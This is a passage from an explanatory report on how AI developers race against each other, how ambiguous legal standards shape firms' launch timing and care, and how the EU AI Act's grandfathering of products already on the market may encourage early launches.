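Economists and game theorists have modelled competition between AI developers in more detail. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing through a fixed number of rounds towards a large prize. In each round a developer can be safe, which costs money, or unsafe, which is faster but may lead to a setback that wipes out its earnings. An unsafe developer also runs a known risk of being discovered, in which case it earns nothing that round. In a simulated population of 100 players, strategies that earned more spread by imitation.

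Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of a setback. In a short race, the prize matters far more than income along the way. If two safe developers racing each other earn 1 each, the average payoffs in such a race are roughly as follows:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 |

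A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe. Han and colleagues found that when an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, developers do better collectively by being safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, but safe conduct spreads only above 78%. In general, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one.

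Neither formula includes the chance of discovery. A developer that is discovered loses one round's income, which is small compared with the prize, so in a short race doubt about this kind of enforcement would hardly matter. Discovery matters much more in long races, and in some of them developers act more safely than is best for their combined payoffs. But Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the players' average payoff, so their results don't show what is best for users or bystanders.

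In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically weaker. The participants were not running companies, and the researchers had not planned the last two analyses in advance.

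In other models, the danger threatens every firm. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm wants to stop developing if the risk of disaster is high enough and its rival also stops. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too and replied, "I think so." In the model, the race ends before the risk becomes too high if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, but both may keep going until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

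In their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady pace. They find that firms always race when the danger is low and can hold back when it is high. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

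*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for such a race. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' payoffs. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

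A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three labs the threshold is 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.3%, and most of the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds.

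These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a level of competition that would lead racing labs to spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%, and competition would explain less of the gap.

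Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so in the model they keep racing. Replacing it with an equally permissive law would remove any doubt about whether the commitments are binding, but each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

### What ambiguity adds to a race

None of these models includes doubt about what a rule will say or when it will apply. Firms in them may be unsure whether disaster will strike, who will win or what a rival is doing, but they know the rules. *Trust or Check?* (2026) does include regulation, and finds that unsafe developers can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak, but weak enforcement differs from uncertain enforcement. The models also deal mainly with how fast firms develop AI, which may differ from how fast they deploy it. *Social physics in the age of artificial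 intelligence* (2026) adds that most such work assumes a winner-takes-all race and neglects the social context.

Firms can therefore race to launch without ambiguity, and fast launches in an unsettled area of law are not evidence that ambiguity caused them. In the hiring example, a developer that knew its tool would be worth 11 would launch at once, with or without a rival. Ambiguity makes it wait, and fear of a rival can cancel that delay. Under a clear, strict rule that made the tool certain to be worth 6, however, no developer would launch, because doing so would lose 3.55. Compared with that rule, ambiguity combined with competition brings a product to market that would otherwise have stayed off it.

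Ambiguity may also make it harder for firms to trust one another to hold back. Suppose the developer of a CV sorter thinks "an appropriate level of accuracy" requires six months of testing, while its rival thinks one month is enough. The careful developer falls five months behind and cannot count on a regulator to correct the rival. It may therefore cut its own testing, even if both developers would have accepted a six-month rule binding on both. This is an inference from the race models and the experiment, neither of which tested it. It would apply most strongly where firms compete closely and cannot see how much testing their rivals do.

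Companies can also influence the law when it is clear. US states had barred carmakers from selling directly to customers for more than fifty years when Tesla set out to change those laws, and according to Barry and Pollman it won several of the fights. But an unclear law makes this strategy easier, because a company can argue that legislators never had its product in mind and keep selling while regulators and courts work out whether that is true.

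## The case that ambiguity changes which firms launch and how much care they take

The developer of the hiring tool chooses how thoroughly to test it as well as when to launch it. A vague rule can change how much testing it does even if the launch date stays the same.

The legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee analysed this choice in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They found that doubt about a legal standard can lead a firm to take more care than the law is meant to require (over-compliance) or less (under-compliance). Either can happen even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

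### How doubt changes the amount of care

Suppose care, such as testing and better data, costs a developer 1 per unit. A court will later decide how much care the law required, and the developer pays a penalty of 20 if it took less. If the developer knows that the court will require 10 units, it takes 10, because any less would incur the penalty and any more would add expense without benefit.

Now suppose the developer knows only that the court's figure follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on 10. If it takes x units of care, its expected cost is

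x + 20 × (chance that the court requires more than x)

The standard deviation measures how far the court's figure typically is from 10. The developer compares the best positive amount of care with taking no care.

| Standard deviation | Best positive amount of care | Chance of a penalty at that amount | Expected cost | Expected cost with no care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no doubt) | 10 | 0% | 10.0 | 20.0 |
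| 1 | 12.0 | 2% | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 17% | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 13.6 | 30% | 19.7 | 18.5 |

With a standard deviation of 1, extra care is worth its cost. Going from 10 units to 12 costs 2 and cuts the chance of a penalty from 50% to 2%, which saves 9.6 in expected penalties. With a standard deviation of 7, care protects the developer poorly. It could spend 13.6 and still have a 30% chance of paying the penalty, so it does better to take no care and expect to pay, with an 8% chance that the court would require nothing.

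As doubt grows, the developer's care rises to about 14.8 units, then falls slightly to about 14.5 when the standard deviation reaches 6. Just above 6, care drops abruptly to none. Real developers would seldom stop testing altogether, because customers want a tool that works, so "none" here is best read as no more care than customers would demand anyway.

The working-paper version of the 1986 article, Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, gives a general condition. Let x now stand for how dangerous the firm's conduct is, L(x) for the harm it does to others, and F(x) for the chance that a court finds it illegal. A prime marks how fast each rises with x. At the level of danger that is best for society, x*, the firm gains or loses from being slightly more dangerous according to the sign of

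[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The left-hand term is the extra harm the firm expects not to pay for, because a court may not hold it liable. The right-hand term is the increase in the chance of liability multiplied by the full damages for harm. The firm under-complies if the total is positive and over-complies if it is negative.

The right-hand term exists because a firm that narrowly misses the standard pays for all the harm it causes. If courts charged only for the harm that the shortfall added, doubt would always lead to too little care. A fixed fine like the one in the example also jumps suddenly at the standard, so it too can produce over-compliance. Calfee and Craswell also show that managers who dislike risk have a stronger incentive to over-comply. The working paper derives these results mathematically and has no data on how firms behave.

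### Firms with little to lose

Limited assets also affect how much care a start-up takes. Suppose a court could recover at most 12 from a start-up, while a well-known company would lose 40, including damage to its reputation.

| Most the firm can lose | No doubt | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 0 |
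| 40 | 10 | 12.4 | 17.6 | 19.0 |

All three firms take 10 units of care under a clear standard. A little doubt about the standard makes the start-up give up, because the extra care it would need for safety costs more than it stands to lose. The well-known company takes more care as the doubt grows.

Weak enforcement has the same effect as a smaller penalty. If a company that could lose 20 expects only a 60% chance of inspection, its expected penalty for falling short is 12, and it makes the same choices as the start-up. A vague standard is therefore more likely to produce carelessness where regulators are short of staff. Strict enforcement of a vague standard may instead make firms over-test harmless products.

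### When the careful firms leave

Firms that stay in the market may take more or less care, but some will drop out. Suppose 100 developers could each launch a CV sorter that would earn 15 before the costs of care and penalties. Forty are well-known companies with 40 each to lose, and sixty are start-ups with 12 each. Each tool's expected harm to job applicants is 4 units if its developer takes no care and 1 unit if its developer takes 10 units of care.

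Under a clear standard, every developer spends 10 on care, launches and earns 5. Total expected harm is 100. If the standard becomes vague, with a standard deviation of 5, a well-known company's expected cost rises to 20.2, so it would lose money by launching and stays out. A start-up takes no care, expects to pay 11.7 in penalties and still earns 3.3. Launches fall from 100 to 60, but total expected harm rises to 240. Harm could rise further if employers who would have bought from the well-known companies bought from the start-ups instead.

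The result depends on how many careless firms there are and how much each tool earns. If only 20 of the 100 developers were start-ups, total harm would fall to 80. If each tool earned 25 instead of 15, the well-known companies would stay in the market and test more thoroughly than under the clear standard. Ambiguity does the most damage through sorting when profits are low and many firms have little to lose.

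The example also assumes that large firms find a vague law more threatening than small ones do. That fits Baker and Raskolnikov's finding that vagueness can raise a firm's expected penalty, but the limited evidence from AI companies suggests the opposite. *Regulating emerging technologies*, a study of how the EU drafted its voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, found that smaller firms preferred legal certainty, while larger and more influential AI developers often preferred uncertainty.

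The study's explanation is that nobody knows the relevant facts about a new technology well, but officials regard some companies as experts. Those companies can then shape the version of the facts that legal decisions will rely on. A developer that expects regulators to adopt its view of adequate testing has less doubt than its rivals about what will be required, or expects a more lenient standard. It might stay in the market while a careful start-up without that influence leaves. Ambiguity would then favor influential firms, with no clear effect on the average level of care.

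Large companies also differ from one another. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to sign the finished code, according to *Developments in Accountable AI*, a review of the field by the Wharton business school. Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties", and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These decisions show that size alone does not determine a company's attitude to legal risk, but not which companies test their products best or whether any held back a launch.

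Where regulators approve products before sale, an unclear standard may instead drive out start-ups, which can least afford the delays that Stern found.

### Ambiguity as a useful screen

A vague rule may drive out the firms whose products matter least. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) starts from the problem that a regulator cannot see how much a firm would gain from a practice it wants to adopt. EU competition law, for example, exempts certain restrictive contracts between suppliers and distributors from a general ban if the firms' market shares are below 30%. If everyone could measure market shares perfectly, a firm with a 25% share would use such a contract even if it gained almost nothing, and a firm with a 35% share would not use one even if it gained a great deal.

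In practice, firms find it hard to predict how the regulator will measure their market. The regulator might estimate the 25% firm's share at above 30% and penalize it, so that firm goes ahead only if the contract is worth the risk. It might also estimate the 35% firm's share at below 30%, so that firm may take the chance if it has enough to gain.

Lang's numerical example shows how well this can work. A firm's conduct does 200 units of harm on average, its private gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 600, and the penalty is 600. If gains and harm count equally, the best clear rule allows conduct with expected harm below 300. Now suppose the regulator's estimate of harm can be wrong by up to 300 in either direction, with every error equally likely.

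| Expected harm | Under the clear rule | Chance of a penalty with doubt | Expected penalty with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Legal | 25% | 150 |
| 450 | Illegal | 75% | 450 |

When firms are unsure of the rule, the expected penalty equals the expected harm, so a firm goes ahead only if it gains more than others lose. Total gains minus harm are 30% higher than under the clear rule. Across the twelve combinations of assumptions Lang tried, the largest possible improvement ranged from 30% to 305%. The general theorem shows only that some doubt helps, as long as there is not too much.

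Ambiguity favours valuable products only when firms can pay the penalties. A start-up with only 200 to lose faces an expected penalty of 150 for conduct that does 450 of harm, so it goes ahead whenever it would gain more than 150. Ambiguity can therefore leave firms with few assets willing to launch harmful products that well-funded firms would hold back.

The chance of a penalty must also rise with the harm, which is doubtful when nobody knows which measure a regulator will use. The developer of a melanoma app might choose a test that catches more cancers and find that the regulator cares more about false alarms. The developer's chance of a penalty would then depend on guessing the right measure as well as on how safe the app is.

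Lang concludes that uncertainty already present in a law need not be a defect, but does not recommend making laws vague on purpose. Lang accepts that uncertainty may make regulators less accountable and lead firms to waste money on safeguards and evidence.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, extend the argument from whether firms act to how much care they take. A single clear standard leads firms with very different costs to take the same amount of care. In the earlier example, developers who pay 0.5, 1 or 1.5 for a unit of care would all take 10. If the standard were uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1, they would take 12.4, 12.0 and 11.8 respectively, so the developers with the lowest costs would take the most care.

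A second effect comes from what firms believe the law requires. The working-paper version, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), considers people who know that the law requires "reasonable" care but not what counts as reasonable. They know their own costs better than anyone else's, so they sensibly use them to estimate what the law requires. A developer with a large stock of old job applications can test cheaply, assumes that others can too, and expects the law to require a lot of testing. A developer without such data expects the law to require less. If these beliefs reflect real differences in cost, each developer moves closer to the amount of care that suits its own situation.

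If two rival firms disagree about whether the law requires six months of testing or one, each may still be making a sensible choice given its own costs, unless their costs are similar and one is careless. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci find that legal uncertainty improves the incentives of firms with unusually high or low costs and worsens those of firms in the middle, so the overall effect depends on the mix of firms.

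Both papers argue from theoretical models and use no data on AI developers. Their case is strongest where a developer understands its product's risks better than the regulator does, can pay for any harm the product causes, and faces only moderate uncertainty about the rules. Established makers of hiring software may meet those conditions. A new company building on someone else's general-purpose AI model may not know enough about its product's risks to respond as the papers assume.

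### Paperwork in place of care

In the models so far, a firm can lower its chance of a penalty only by making its conduct safer, but it may also be able to do so by producing evidence of care. Suppose a unit of paperwork costs 0.5 and persuades a court as much as a unit of real care, which costs 1. With a penalty of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the firm would take no care and produce 17.6 units of paperwork, enough to appear more careful than the law requires.

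Researchers use the term "symbolic compliance" for adopting committees, documents or reviews that satisfy the rules without changing what the firm does. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes two precedents. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel departments and procedures, which could operate without producing real reform. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. Vague duties encourage symbolic compliance because courts may treat a procedure as evidence that the firm took its duty seriously.

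Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Many companies had created specialist roles, formal fairness tests and documentation. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often put building products ahead of this work. Some practitioners feared their reviews were becoming "check-the-box" exercises. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning people who knew how to do it.

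Practitioners in a 2023 study ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify their model. A law that requires "appropriate" accuracy or fairness without naming a measure leaves room for this. A law that named the measure and a minimum score would remove the choice, although the measure might be a bad one. A clear law that required only documents would also produce paperwork, so vagueness is just one possible cause of it.

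The review also found that the prospect of regulation leads companies to spend more on responsible AI. Staff cite future rules such as the AI Act to persuade managers to fund it. An unsettled rule can therefore increase real care, especially in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Start-ups found it harder to prioritize this work because they were struggling to survive, which fits the prediction that firms with little to lose take less care.

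These findings come mostly from interviews, which 106 of the studies used; only two used controlled experiments. They show that AI staff worry about empty procedures and often lack the time and expertise to do better, but not that legal ambiguity causes the problem, since most complaints concern staffing, deadlines and budgets. Deng and colleagues say only that symbolic compliance "may already be emerging" in AI. Few of the studies covered generative AI, and the review calls for research on leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

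### Redesigning a product to escape the rules

A developer can also change the product, or its description, so that a rule no longer applies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways to do this under the AI Act and calls the practice "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, because it obeys the wording of the law while defeating its purpose. The incentive is to avoid the cost of compliance, which some estimates put as high as €400,000 per system.

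The table gives some of their examples and considers whether each one depends on vague wording.

| What the developer wants to avoid | Possible move | Does it depend on vague wording? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an AI system | Present the output as advice and have a person make the decision | Yes: it is arguable how much autonomy a system needs |
| Rules for products on the market | Describe commercial work as scientific research | Yes: the research exemption does not clearly exclude companies' own research |
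| High-risk rules for education | Market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model | Partly: much depends on how the developer describes its purpose |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | Keep training below 10²⁵ calculations, for example by using a large model to train a smaller one | No: the threshold is a precise number |
| A developer's duties, for a firm that adapts someone else's system | Change the instructions given to the model instead of retraining it | Yes: it is unclear what counts as a "substantial modification" |

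Clearer wording would make some of these moves harder, but with a precise threshold, developers also know exactly where to stop. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified. Replacing a vague term with a number may therefore reduce doubt without reducing avoidance. The definition of "safety component" that legislators adopted in July 2026 could have the same effect if developers start describing safety functions as user assistance.

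Vague wording also makes redesign risky, because a court may reject the developer's reading of the law. Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply to it in one case because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state. A cautious company might comply rather than rely on a doubtful reading, while a company with little to lose might take the risk. The option to redesign could therefore further separate cautious firms from less cautious ones.

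Yew and colleagues found few documented cases of firms doing any of this in response to the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote. They supported most of their predictions with parallels from other areas of law. The Act's high-risk duties for listed uses do not start until December 2027, so many developers have not yet had to choose between complying and redesigning.

If developers do redesign their products, fewer systems could count as high-risk without any drop in risky deployment. A CV sorter that ranks applicants for a recruiter to approve may do nearly as much harm as one that rejects them automatically, because people tend to rely too heavily on a computer's advice. If its developer persuaded regulators that it was not an AI system under the Act, the Act's rules on human oversight, which might have reduced that harm, would not apply.

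## Do new rules reach products already on the market?

In the hiring-tool example, the developer does better to launch early if it sees more than about a 38% chance that the tool will be exempt from a strict rule. If the rule will apply to every tool in use, the developer does better to wait. So whether ambiguity delays or speeds up launches depends partly on whether a new rule covers products already on the market. Economists have studied how people respond when it does not, though in forestry and trucking rather than software.

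### Landowners and woodpeckers

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees in the southern United States. Once a colony settles on private land, the Endangered Species Act restricts cutting trees there. Landowners may cut their pines freely until the birds arrive, and an owner who never lets the pines grow old will never attract the birds.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, modelled the owner's choice. Let p be the chance that the restrictions will come to apply, L the value the owner would then lose, and C the cost of felling the trees before their best age. Cutting early pays if

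p × L > C

Keeping enough habitat for one woodpecker colony cost a landowner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber. If the loss would be $100,000 and felling early costs $10,000, the owner cuts once the chance that woodpeckers move in and the wildlife agency finds them exceeds 10%. Cutting before the birds arrive is legal, so better detection leads to more felling.

To test this, Lueck and Michael used a US Forest Service survey of randomly chosen plots in North Carolina. Surveyors visited the plots in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, when the woodpecker rules were at their strictest. Between the visits, owners cut 385 of the 1,199 privately owned plots that could have become woodpecker habitat. Lueck and Michael counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds may travel 15 miles to find a new home. They estimated how a plot's chance of being cut changed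 with the number of colonies, adjusting for the trees' age, species and value, and for site quality and type of owner.

For a stand of 50-year-old trees with no colonies of the birds within 15 miles, the estimated chance of felling was 44.1%. With 171 colonies, typical of the area where the birds were most common, it was 50.9%. The increase was also six to seven percentage points for 30- and 70-year-old stands. Owners in areas with many colonies cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger, on average, than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners cut much earlier than that all owners cut slightly earlier. For example, if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

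The evidence is moderately strong. The results for the 10-mile and 15-mile counts were statistically significant, although some pass the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test. The results for the 5-mile count were not significant, possibly because the law already prohibited felling on some of the closest plots. Land near many woodpeckers may also differ from other land in ways the survey did not record.

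Lueck and Michael estimate that owners' early felling cleared an extra 5,090 to 15,144 acres in six years. That was only 0.5% to 1.6% of the region's pine forest that was old enough for the birds, but under ideal conditions it could have housed 25 to 76 colonies. For comparison, only 84 colonies lived on private land in the Sandhills, the birds' main stronghold in the state, in the early 1980s.

The effect had largely disappeared by the mid-1990s. In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) used a survey of 530 landowners covering 1993 to 1997. They estimated that felling age differed by 0.72 years between areas with few and many woodpecker colonies, compared with 2 years when they applied similar methods to the 1980s data. In the models that account for trees not yet felled, the woodpecker estimates varied in sign and were not statistically significant.

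Lueck and Michael suggest two explanations. The later survey recorded less about the trees and their value, so it may have missed a real effect. The agency had also softened its approach. In 1992 it drafted guidance that halved the old-growth acreage an owner had to keep for each colony, and in 1995 it began promising no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing birds. These changes reduced both the owner's possible loss and some of the doubt about future restrictions, so the study cannot show which reduction mattered more. Owners who sold pine straw, a garden mulch they can gather without disturbing woodpeckers, had less to lose if the birds came and did not cut early, which supports the basic argument.

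### A rule with a date and a rule that may never apply

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied sales of freight trucks around the start of new emission standards. The standards applied to new vehicles, so a company could avoid the cost of compliance by replacing its trucks sooner. Sales rose sharply just before the standards took effect and slumped afterwards. The slump suggests that at least some companies moved up purchases they would have made anyway.

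These buyers knew which vehicles the standards would cover and when they would start, so they rushed in anticipation of the rules rather than because of ambiguity. Only the woodpecker study involves doubt about whether a rule would apply, and even there the doubt did not make early felling attractive. As with the hiring tool, the incentive to act early grows as the restriction becomes more certain, and owners near many colonies were more likely to face one.

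Uncertainty can still affect timing, for example when a developer doesn't know the cut-off date. A truck buyer could wait until the last weeks before the standards took effect, but a landowner who didn't know when the birds would come could not safely wait at all. An unknown date should therefore lead people to act sooner than they would like, over a longer period, instead of in the spike that a known date should produce.

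A proposed rule falls between these cases because people know roughly what it will require but not whether or when it will take effect. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report from North Carolina in 1999, when regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year.

Ambiguity can also strengthen the rush to launch before new rules apply, because it can make complying with them more costly. In the earlier example of a developer choosing how much care to take, a vague standard could cost the developer nearly twice as much as a clear one, so a certain exemption would be worth nearly twice as much. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to launch early when existing products are certain to be exempt and the duties for later ones are vague.

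### What the AI Act exempts

The EU has created roughly that combination for many high-risk systems. *Article 111* of the EU AI Act covers products that reached the market before the law's duties began.

| Product | Launched before | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system for a listed use, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly from that date |
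| High-risk AI in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly from that date |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI in certain large EU-wide IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark its output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

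Only high-risk systems for private customers can stay exempt indefinitely. The other products get extra time, so launching them early only postpones the duties. The Act's bans, such as the one on sexual deepfakes, apply to both old and new systems.

The exemption covers a design, not just the copies already sold. According to the preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendment, one unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A developer that sells its CV sorter to a single employer in November 2027 could sell the same version to a thousand more in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Truck buyers had to buy every truck early to avoid the standards, whereas this developer needs only one early customer. (A preamble guides courts in interpreting an EU law but is not itself binding.)

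The exemption also covers "operators", a term that includes the employers who use the CV sorter. They would not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, such as those on human oversight, but discrimination and data protection law would still apply to them.

If a system's design changes significantly after the cut-off, the exemption ends and the developer must meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system complies). But it is unclear which changes count as significant. A recital in the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", a term used elsewhere in the Act. The Act defines that term partly by whether the developer planned for the change in its first conformity assessment, which an exempt system may never have had.

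Lawyers disagree on how closely the two terms match. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte argues in *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* that they are not identical and that existing guidance on one cannot simply be applied to the other. It lists changes that might end the exemption, from adjustments to the operating software to a complete technical redesign. It advises companies to record a system's design before the cut-off, including training methods and decision thresholds, and to review even minor changes afterwards. Another law firm, Cobalt, also notes in its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment leaves the question open.

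This doubt lowers the value of launching early. Suppose a developer updates its CV-sorting tool every three months, and each update has a 5% chance of ending the exemption. After five years, or 20 updates, the tool has about a 36% chance of still being exempt. Even if the tool lost its exemption, the developer would have gained some time without the duties.

A developer could keep the exemption by updating its system less, which might leave known faults in place. If tests in 2028 showed that the CV sorter was rejecting qualified older applicants, retraining it might count as a significant change. The developer would have to weigh fixing the fault against the cost of complying with the whole Act. An exemption can therefore increase the harm from a system years after its launch, even if the developer did not rush that launch.

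The incentive to launch early is much weaker for general-purpose models. A developer that released one before August 2025 gained at most two extra years to comply. Existing systems got only four months to meet the rule on marking generated content, and the length of that grace period was uncertain until late in the negotiations. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed six months and the Parliament three. Another transparency rule requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm SZA finds it unclear whether this rule applies to systems launched before August 2026, but a notice is easy to add, so few developers would rush a launch to avoid it.

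### How the cut-off moved

The original Act exempted high-risk systems launched before 2 August 2026, the day the duties for listed uses were due to begin. When the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties, it was unclear whether the cut-off for exemption would move too, because the Act set it as a calendar date in a different article from the start dates. If legislators had changed only the start dates, a CV sorter launched in early 2027 would have had no high-risk duties until December 2027, when it would have had to start complying.

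In late May 2026, the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported legal commentary suggesting that companies might still need to enter the market by 2 August to be exempt. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte described a separate debate about whether the postponement would cover the substantive requirements or only some of the penalties, and advised companies to keep planning for August.

The July amendment settled the matter by replacing the calendar date in Article 111 with a reference to the date when the high-risk duties start. That date depends on the type of system, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the cut-off for each of the two types. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the large US law firm Orrick, likewise puts the cut-off for listed uses at 2 December 2027.

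Developers of hiring tools were therefore unsure for several months which date would apply. To be certain of an exemption, a developer had to launch before August 2026, up to 16 months earlier than turned out to be necessary. This uncertainty made their position more like the landowners' than the truck buyers'.

The Parliament and the Council set fixed dates for the duties to start. Cuatrecasas explains that the Commission had wanted them to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready, with a final deadline in case it never did. A developer seeking exemption would then have had to guess when the confirmation would come. With fixed dates, it can keep testing until late 2027, or launch sooner and keep improving the tool, because only changes made from the cut-off onwards can affect its exemption.

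### The predicted rush

Critics of the postponement expect companies to use the extra time to launch systems that would not comply. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its developer substantially alters it (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). In *AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, also predicts a rush to launch.

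Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the incentive to launch before the rules apply is greatest for riskier systems, because they have the most obligations to avoid. If so, exempting products already on the market would lead developers that expect strict rules for their most harmful systems to launch those first instead of holding them back, which would reverse the best argument that ambiguity protects the public.

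In Lueck and Michael's formula, p is 1 if the duties are certain to arrive, and a developer gains by launching early whenever it would lose more by complying than by hurrying. A developer whose tool could pass the requirements would lose only the cost of compliance. Even the high estimate of €400,000 is small beside a €10 million launch, and the mistakes and unhappy customers from a rushed launch could easily cost more than complying. A developer whose tool could never pass would lose the whole business, so the exemption is worth most to the makers of the worst products. As with the woodpeckers, a small share of companies could do a large share of the harm by rushing.

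*European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (December 2025), by the law firm Cooley, also predicted that the exemption would encourage the "accelerated launch" of products for most businesses. Cooley advises companies and was not campaigning against the postponement, so its agreement with the critics adds some weight to the prediction.

The most serious objection is that companies update software often. A company that sells the same CV sorter for years will probably lose customers to better products. If it built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, it may also have to replace that model when the supplier retires it, and a regulator could well treat the replacement as a significant change. The exemption should therefore matter most for systems that change slowly, such as a credit-scoring formula a bank keeps for years, and least for products built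 on the newest models.

Customers may also insist on compliance. A large employer that fears discrimination claims might refuse to buy a tool without the test results and documentation that the Act requires. Public authorities have a particular reason to ask for them, since their suppliers must comply by August 2030. But some private buyers may prefer an exempt system because it spares them duties of their own. A small employer that wants a cheap CV sorter has little reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect rejected applicants.

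The rush to launch before the cut-off is still only a prediction. Cooley, ECNL and the people Soares interviewed all gave their views before the amendment took effect, and none offered figures on launches. A normal number of launches in 2026 would not disprove the prediction, because developers that know the cut-off have little reason to hurry a year ahead. The early retirement of two Stable Diffusion versions is only one example of the opposite response, and image generators get no lasting exemption from the marking rule anyway.

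### Data that would settle the question

Researchers would need to know when each high-risk system first reached an EU customer and when its design last changed. The EU's database of high-risk systems won't be enough, because developers of exempt systems don't have to register them. Release notes, sales contracts and employers' purchasing records could supply some of the missing dates.

Comparing the two cut-offs would help test whether exemption drives launches. If it does, launches of hiring and credit systems should bunch just before December 2027, and launches of AI in regulated products just before August 2028. A general surge in AI products would affect both groups at the same time. Launches should also bunch less for systems intended for public authorities, because their exemption runs out. Researchers would have to follow sales of new designs into 2029 to see whether a slump followed,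 as it did for trucks. Otherwise they could mistake launches that developers had brought forward for extra ones.

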